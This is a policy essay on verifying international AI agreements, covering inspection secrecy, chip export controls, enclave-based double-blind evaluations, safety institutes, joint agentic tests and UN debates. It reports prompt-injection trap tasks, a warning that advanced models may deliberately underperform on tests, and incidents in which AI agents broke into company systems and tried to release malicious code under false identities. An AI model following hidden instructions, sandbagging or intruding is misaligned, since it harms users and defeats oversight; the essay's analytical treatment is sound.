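Training methods are harder to protect because people can remember them. An inspector who re-runs part of a training log needs the developer's code and data, which reveal how the developer uses its chips so efficiently. A country with fewer chips might value that knowledge more than any other secret at the site. In theory, the inspecting side could send software instead of people. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that both parties can check a program line by line to make sure it doesn't store or transmit anything it shouldn't, which they can't do with a human inspector.

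Inspection can also expose military work done in a shared data centre. To rule out a secret training run, inspectors need to account for nearly all of the chips' time. If an operator leaves its military jobs out of the log, the gap looks like a violation, but including them shows inspectors how much military work there is and when it happens.

An agreement could exclude military sites. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because visits might have helped the United States choose targets. The deal could still work because making nuclear material requires large, specialised plants. A military data centre needs only enough ordinary AI chips to train a forbidden model, so the same exemption would leave a much bigger gap in an AI agreement.

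Even counting chips carries some security risk. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the fear that disclosing the chips' locations or allowing inspections would help spies and saboteurs. It argues that negotiators handled similar worries about nuclear weapons and could do so again with some preparation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that inspectors in a data centre might learn what security systems it uses, but says that methods for proving how much computing a training run used probably have little bearing on frontier capabilities. This is a good reason to start with hardware, since inspectors can learn a fair amount about chips without learning how to build a better model.

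Test results are more sensitive. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of network, a rival learns what the model's owner could do. If the test finds a way past the model's safeguards, the rival learns how to attack every copy in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors could watch a developer's own staff carry out the tests. They acknowledge that it may be hard to give inspectors enough access to confirm which model the staff are testing without creating a security risk.

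The inspecting side also has secrets to protect. Harack gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge. A developer that sees the questions in advance can also train its model to pass the test without making the model any safer.

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a limit on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a better chance. It argues that a race to build such a system defeats its own purpose. In the worked example, if both governments believed this, the agreement would be worth more than 20 to each of them and cheating would gain them less than 30, so they could tolerate a greater loss of secrets.

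### Who gains from a limit?

A state may reject a limit even if inspectors could check it without learning any secrets, because the limit could weaken the state relative to its rival.

Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 10. If they freeze both totals, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage while the agreement lasts. If they set a common cap of 100, the leader has to stop growing while the follower catches up. A common cap of 50 would force the leader to switch off half its chips while letting the follower expand fivefold. Each of these limits would slow AI development in at least one of the countries, and each would clearly put one of them at a disadvantage.

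The gap in computing power between the United States and China is large enough to make this a practical problem. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Comparing two sites doesn't give the national totals, but chip production also suggests a large gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think US export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. A freeze in the next few years would therefore suit the United States far better than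 China.

The Horinger study also shows how much outsiders can learn without permission, since Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images and public documents. This kind of monitoring made the naval treaties possible. It rarely shows what a site is used for, so it would support a limit on buildings better than a limit on training.

States have accepted unequal limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to three-fifths of the large-warship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States, and it held for over a decade before Japan abandoned it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments have always used such agreements to gain an advantage as well as to reduce weapons and make war less likely. He shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

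Coe and Vaynman doubt that the wish for superiority alone can prevent a deal. A state that wants to stay ahead should prefer to spend less doing so, and it could compensate its rival for accepting a limit. For China, the obvious compensation would be better access to American chips or models, but in 2026 the US government was mostly trying to restrict both.

### Chip controls and the distillation dispute

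The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that remote access had become a way round its restrictions on physical shipments.

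According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. This is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. That many H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier training. It also adds up the capacity of linked data centres so that an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work.

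The United States has loosened some export controls and tightened others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased licence reviews for some chips bound for China. The November rule also formally repealed most of a Biden-era framework that would have controlled chip exports worldwide and restricted exports of some model weights. But it added licence requirements for five countries where the US government saw a risk of chips being passed on to China. One of them is Singapore, whose safety institute works with the American one in the Network.

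These controls make verification harder for China to accept. A compute limit would need a complete registry of AI chips, which would also show the United States which foreign data centres serve Chinese companies. China would have to hand over evidence that the United States could use to tighten the controls. This is the commitment problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, and it would arise even if China intended to keep the agreement.

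The United States has a similar fear about its models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since 2024. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the campaigns involved millions of exchanges, and quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

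China's two official replies differed. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to its own strength in science and technology, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and threatened countermeasures against any sanctions. It also said China was willing to hold professional discussions on AI risks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

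The commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless, but most of its argument was about whether distillation is wrong. It is hard to tell from either side's statements how much the Chinese companies gained from it. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios had argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

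Distillation matters for inspection because it requires only the ability to ask a model questions, and any outside evaluator needs at least that much access. If American officials think ordinary customers can extract valuable secrets this way, they will be slow to give Chinese inspectors deeper access. Limiting the number of questions would reduce the danger considerably, since an inspector who asked 10,000 questions would collect at most 1% as much material as a campaign of a million exchanges. The political damage is harder to limit, because each government now has a public reason to suspect that the other proposes openness or restraint to benefit its own companies.

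### Can technology protect both sides' secrets?

The sensor in the missile treaty changed what inspectors had to see, and supporters of confidential computing hope that technique can do the same for AI. It depends on an enclave, a sealed environment inside a chip.

An old puzzle illustrates the idea. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will say how much money they have. They can write a short program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and then erases them, but they still need to find a computer that they both trust to run it.

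An enclave is meant to be that computer, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The owner of the data centre can't read it.
3. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Both parties compare this with the fingerprint of the program they agreed on.
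4. If the fingerprints match, each party sends in its secret data over an encrypted connection. The program runs, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

In an AI test, the developer would supply the model and the evaluator would supply the questions, and neither would see what the other supplied.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this by the non-profit OpenMined, with staff from the British safety institute and Anthropic. They used an Nvidia H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Each organisation first provided a fake version of its data so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real data. Both then reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it.

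The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and the rest was spent preparing the test and getting both organisations to agree to it. The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve a computation and have an enclave run it.

The test didn't show that the enclave could protect anything valuable. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test data consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warned that larger tests might leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

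A second trial, in 2026, used real secrets. Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The test questions came from Singapore's safety institute and from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. OpenMined, a non-profit, says in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that its 2024 trial had not achieved this.

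The 2026 trial is much better evidence that the trade-off can shrink, at least for commercial tests between organisations that already cooperate. In the worked example, a smaller trade-off corresponds to cutting the loss from 25 towards 15. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect sensitive data.

### Why the trials fall short of verification between rivals

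Enclaves still require the parties to trust that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't work together to steal the secrets (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). In the 2026 trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the chip's signature, while Intel and Nvidia made the hardware. Some of the code also stayed hidden because Google couldn't easily rewrite all of its software in a form the outsiders could inspect.

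The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that took part, knew about the hidden code and accepted it. A Chinese government inspector would have little reason to accept it, because they would be relying on three American companies, all subject to American law, to keep China's test questions secret and report the result honestly. An American inspector testing a model on Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre would face the same problem.

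Harack thinks that AI companies and safety institutes could apply the 2024 method at scale today, and that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. But like Scher and Thiergart, he doubts it would withstand an attack by a major power.

He proposes a data centre that both sides guard together. While a state trains its model, its own hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, which are sealed fingerprints of the data and computations. Later the state would bring the original files to the shared site. Computers there would check that the files matched the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and release only the result. Rivals would first have to agree where to put the site and whose chips to use.

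Even a perfect enclave could test only the models a state submitted, and encryption can't ensure that the tests reveal those models' full capabilities. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced system isn't deliberately underperforming. The 2026 trial was also small by frontier standards. It ran on a machine with a single H100, whereas Trask, Messing and colleagues expect tests of the largest models to need clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them.

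The result of a test can also be a secret. Even if the parties agreed to release only a yes or no, such as whether a model scored below a danger threshold, repeated questions would gradually reveal the score. If there are 128 possible scores, an inspector who can choose a new threshold each time needs only seven answers to find the exact score. An agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as what inspectors could see, and a tighter limit would make them less likely to catch a violation.

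## Why has safety testing stayed in national hands?

Governments have built their own institutes to test AI models, even though testing might look like the easiest part of verification to hand to an international body, because an evaluator can test a model without entering a data centre or counting chips. The two most influential institutes, in Britain and the United States, have moved towards national security work since 2025.

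### How the British and American institutes changed

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce and recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading companies, which helped it win their trust, according to CEPA. The American one was part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shows how technical the early plans were. The American institute planned to develop tests and benchmarks, and Japan's to study evaluation methods and create standards. Britain's released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

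In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* describes as a sign of a sharper focus on national security. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Commerce Department relaunched the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose brief included looking for security risks in foreign models. NIST has also renamed the research consortium that worked with the institute and given it a new focus on innovation and adoption.

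Testing did not decline under the new names. The British institute found the biological weapons vulnerabilities in GPT-5 after it was renamed. But the change made some partners harder to work with. Almost any government might want to compare findings on whether a chatbot is safe, but governments usually discuss weapons and cyberattacks only with their allies.

### How security ties help testing and hinder sharing

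A good test of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent concentrates on the steps where most people fail, and the best information about those steps is often classified. CEPA points out that national institutes can use security information that AI companies don't have, though this requires staff with security clearance and a government that trusts the institute with secrets. An international body would have to get the same information from states that are reluctant to share it, if they share it at all.

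Companies also have reason to prefer an evaluator backed by government security, because they are handing over an unreleased product. When Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety. Within a week, it published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". CEPA traces this to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement among the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

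Only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. If a test relies on Five Eyes intelligence, the institute that ran it may not be free to explain the result to France, Japan or Kenya.

Even unclassified test material can help an attacker. Guidance from Canada's institute, as summarised by the AI Security Institute, recommends as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but only "selective disclosure" of material on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks and on ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

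This advice is sensible, but it means other governments can most easily check the least sensitive findings and have to take the most alarming ones on trust. This mild form of the transparency-security trade-off arises even between friendly governments. Bradley can imagine a warning to China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. China might then receive the warning without the evidence behind it.

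### Three joint tests

The Network was supposed to let institutes pool some of this work. Its membership has not changed, although Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since it began. China had no institute when the Network launched, though Belfield (2024) had noted two months earlier, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, that the Chinese leadership had committed to creating one. The Network has still tested models in Mandarin, without a Chinese institute taking part.

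Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the Network's three published joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and the behaviour of models in ten languages. The United States did not take part in the third, which tested AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

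The third is the largest, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants gathered 156 tasks, most adapted from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

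The agents used simulated tools, so they could not cause real damage. The exercise tested two models across nine languages and produced about 2,800 attempts. Two other models marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and human annotators did the same.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures are hard to interpret because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or using its tools badly, as well as by doing harm. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, chance could easily move a 46% pass rate by eight points in either direction.

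Canada's institute also found that hidden malicious instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The institute expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

The automated marking was unreliable too. One marking model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An agreement that set a maximum failure rate would therefore need to specify who does the marking, since the choice of marker could decide whether a model passed.

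Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which two openly released models attempted hacking puzzles. Signs of faults in the test computers, such as timeouts and missing files, appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which spoiled four of the ten attempts at it. A careless evaluator could have mistaken the effects of these faults for a lack of hacking ability and judged the models safer than they were.

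The exercise was meant to find such problems. Two institutes can't check each other's results until they measure the same thing in the same way, and the tests showed how much still has to be standardised. But Seah and colleagues did not name the models and say the results were not the main focus. No government learned from the exercise whether a particular company had kept a promise.

The work of running the tests also stayed with a few members. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own in the third exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring instruments.

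Lack of money doesn't fully explain why some members have no documented role in running models, because Canada, a wealthy country, has none in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose this arrangement. Either way, a member that contributes tasks but never runs a model hasn't shown that it could check another member's findings on its own.

### What the Network's new name meant

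After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members replaced "safety institutes" in the Network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* described the decision as part of a wider trend. The UK government said the change reflected the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and its announcement presented trustworthy measurement as a way to encourage AI adoption.

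The new name describes the joint tests better than the old one did. It probably also made membership easier to defend in Washington, where the American institute's name no longer included "safety", though the announcement doesn't give this reason. The Network's members have not agreed on what test results are acceptable, a judgement that would be expected of a safety body but not of an institute that only measures models.

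Belfield had hoped that the Network would become much stronger. He proposed developing it in stages into an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites. National institutes would run their first evaluations and build up the Network, and the AI summits would then agree on safeguards. After that, the agency would monitor whether states complied and try out inspections of data centres. States that stayed outside would lose access to the most advanced chips.

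By late 2026 the institutes had reached the second stage. They have guidance on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs, but no agreed safeguards to monitor. The Network can't delay a release or order a member to run a test or publish a result. Belfield expected his institutions to take years or decades, so two slow years don't prove him wrong, but nothing in the Network's current plans leads to inspections. The next guidance will mostly cover testing AI agents.

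### How US testing became an instrument of state power

The American government gained a stronger role in testing during 2026, but it acted on its own. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. It told agencies to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to trusted partners, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are covered, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. An intelligence agency therefore makes the central judgement, rather than the Commerce Department's testing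 centre.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the president could not have created a licensing system without an existing law authorising it or a new one from Congress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order nevertheless laid the foundation for one by setting up a government test that could show when a model had become dangerous.

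Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), so it did not need the new order. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July.

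OpenAI came under similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Commentators agreed that the voluntary system had become compulsory in practice but disagreed about the government's motive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the Fable decision to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model and were continuing a feud with Anthropic over the military use of its products. It calls the result arbitrary but reports that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

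Outsiders can't easily settle this, because the benchmark is classified and the government has kept the rules for using it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. They were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

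Secrecy may make sense if a published threshold would show attackers which models are worth stealing, but it also makes the test nearly useless as evidence for other countries. If American officials announced that a model had passed, a foreign government would not know which abilities they had measured or what score they considered dangerous. Nor would it know whether a late release was due to the test or to a political dispute.

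The episode also gave the US government power that international testing could weaken. For almost three weeks in June, it decided whether people in other countries could use some of the world's best models. A shared testing body might have published a different verdict or asked for a say in the decision. The US has other reasons to object to global governance, but a government that can control access to a technology on its own has little reason to share that control.

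### The White House accord and its auditors

Checks on companies made more progress inside the United States. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, and bring in independent auditors. A board committee at each company would review its progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the government announced no way to enforce it.

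The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

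These audits would reach the fourth level of commitment, outside access, and could be a real advance on self-reporting, because an auditor who can read a company's logs might discover that the company never built a control it had promised. How much the audits reveal will depend on terms that the companies have yet to announce. Each company picks its own auditor, and if each also writes its own standards, a clean audit could mean something different at each of the six companies. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). California passed a law on audit standards in September, which may make the results easier to compare.

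An AI company can let in a domestic auditor much more easily than a foreign inspector. It can choose a firm it trusts, sign a confidentiality agreement and sue if the firm breaks it. Its government doesn't have to worry that a rival's army will read the report. But these protections also limit who can rely on the audit. If an American company promised the US president that it would test its models, China would have to trust an American auditor, paid by that company, to confirm that it had kept the promise.

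### How the European Union tests foreign companies' models

Testing has moved beyond national hands in the European Union. Under the AI Act, the European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on behalf of 27 countries. It can demand documents from a provider, and it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

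The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules and fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales, as The Next Web reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A company with sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The rules apply to American and Chinese providers as well as European ones.

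Member states could create these powers because they already share a legal system, so France and Germany, for example, don't have to trust each other's inspectors. They have long let the Commission enforce competition law across borders, and a company that thinks it has been treated unfairly can go to the EU's courts.

The size of the EU market gives the European Commission leverage over foreign companies, which risk a fine or the loss of their European customers if they refuse to let it test their models. No such leverage would make the United States or China open a government programme to the other, since neither needs the other's permission to use a model at home.

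The Act also avoids the hardest cases by exempting AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. The Commission can therefore examine a model that a company sells to the public but not one that an army keeps for its own use. This exemption probably made the law easier for member states to accept, and it excludes most of the military secrets that make inspection between rivals dangerous. The EU shows that states can share the power to test companies, but it gives little evidence about whether they would let anyone test their own systems.

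Another exemption, which may decide the first major cases, covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, the office found the documents the companies had already provided voluntarily insufficient and wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether any victims were based in the EU.

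The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January. In public, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. On this view, a company that sells models in Europe must manage the dangers that arise while it develops them. If the companies' lawyers are right, the Commission's authority would start only when a model goes on sale, and an agent could attack a European company from inside an American laboratory without breaking the Act.

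If the Commission wins that argument and obtains records that the companies did not volunteer, it will show that a body serving many countries can inspect a foreign AI developer without its consent. No safety institute can do that today. The investigations will be a weaker test of whether the Commission can find violations that a company hides, because the Commission learned of these incidents after the companies disclosed them.

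## Why do governments disagree about who should oversee AI?

The European Commission can demand records from OpenAI because 27 governments gave it that power. But the world's governments have not agreed on who should oversee AI companies, or on whether any international body should. Their leaders argued about it at the United Nations in September 2026, in the General Assembly one day and the Security Council the next.

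### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council presidency, called and chaired the meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Both developers had promised to make their models more secure. Barrot adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident.

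The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France also had to explain why AI belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has dangerous uses. That argument is about people misusing AI, but the incidents that prompted the meeting involved AI agents going beyond what their developers intended. These incidents are harder to fit into the Council's usual work because no state or armed group was behind them.

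Four outsiders briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a common system for reporting them, according to Xinhua. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Amodei went furthest, asking for a way to verify commitments.

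The two leading AI powers did not take up that request. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said governments must not let their talks on AI "drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and hoped for an early agreement on a global framework with broad support. He also attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and attempts to make countries choose sides, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). The obvious target was the United States, which restricts chip sales to China and organises groups of partners around its own technology.

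The meeting was a briefing, so the Council took no decision. Barrot calls it the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that will take time but is irreversible. Later events mostly support the prediction that it will take time. Six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, the EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under European law in October, and China ratified the treaty for a new AI organisation in Shanghai in November. None of these steps gave the UN a role in checking AI developers.

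### Why the US government rejects global governance

In the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle an industry he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the government would watch it through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His argument was partly economic, that regulation would slow growth, and partly political, that only the American government should restrain American companies.

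His officials had made the economic argument at greater length in June, at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as saying that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". Helberg proposed "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to digital sovereignty, the belief that a country should build and control its whole technology supply chain. He considers a country sovereign if it can contribute to future breakthroughs by specialising and working with trusted partners. A country that took this advice would probably depend on American chips or models for much of its AI, and would have to trust the US government to keep allowing their sale.

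Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, told the same summit that American companies, not governments, had built the most advanced AI. He thought no state-directed rival could keep pace with countries that unleash their private sectors, and he wanted to "dispel the myth" of global governance developing at the UN or in China's new organisation. He said more than 20 countries supported the American alternative, a declaration on AI opportunity.

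Kratsios was harsher in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which praises that speech, interprets it to mean that the UN will not dictate American AI policy and that the United States will lead the field forever. The 2026 wording at least leaves room for dialogue, as long as nobody gains authority through it. The deal with China on AI incidents meets this condition because each government decides what to tell the other.

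The growth argument is much stronger against some kinds of oversight than others. A cap on training would plainly slow American companies down. But Amodei suggested to the Council that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and an inspector who checked compliance with that ban would hardly affect the industry's growth. If the administration refused such an inspector, it would have to justify the refusal on grounds of sovereignty or national security.

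### What China means by governance through the UN

Chinese diplomats regularly describe the UN as the "main channel" for global AI governance, as Li Song, China's envoy in Vienna, did in April in Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). This position dates to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles: countries should respect one another's sovereignty over how they use AI, and develop AI as a global public good under the UN.

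These principles conflict less than they seem to, because China mostly uses "governance" to mean coordination between states. Fu asked the Council for closer alignment of national strategies, rules and technical standards, which would leave each government in charge of its own companies. China already regulates its own companies, and Reuters notes that it has rules on algorithms and training data and requires clear labels on AI-generated content.

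Fu also told the Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. In December 2024 he had said that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and imposing rules on others, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). This is a reasonable complaint about export controls from a country that cannot buy the best chips, but a government could use the same principle to refuse international inspections.

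Chinese officials have been vague about inspections inside China. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework, which is much weaker than an offer to admit inspectors. In the Council, Fu supported better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, but Xinhua's report of his speech includes nothing that would give foreigners access to Chinese laboratories.

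### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, including Iran and Vietnam.

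China became the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement when its legislature voted to do so on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China would keep working to get it running. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that he expected it to focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. WAICO is therefore still being set up, and in the summer it had not yet settled its leadership.

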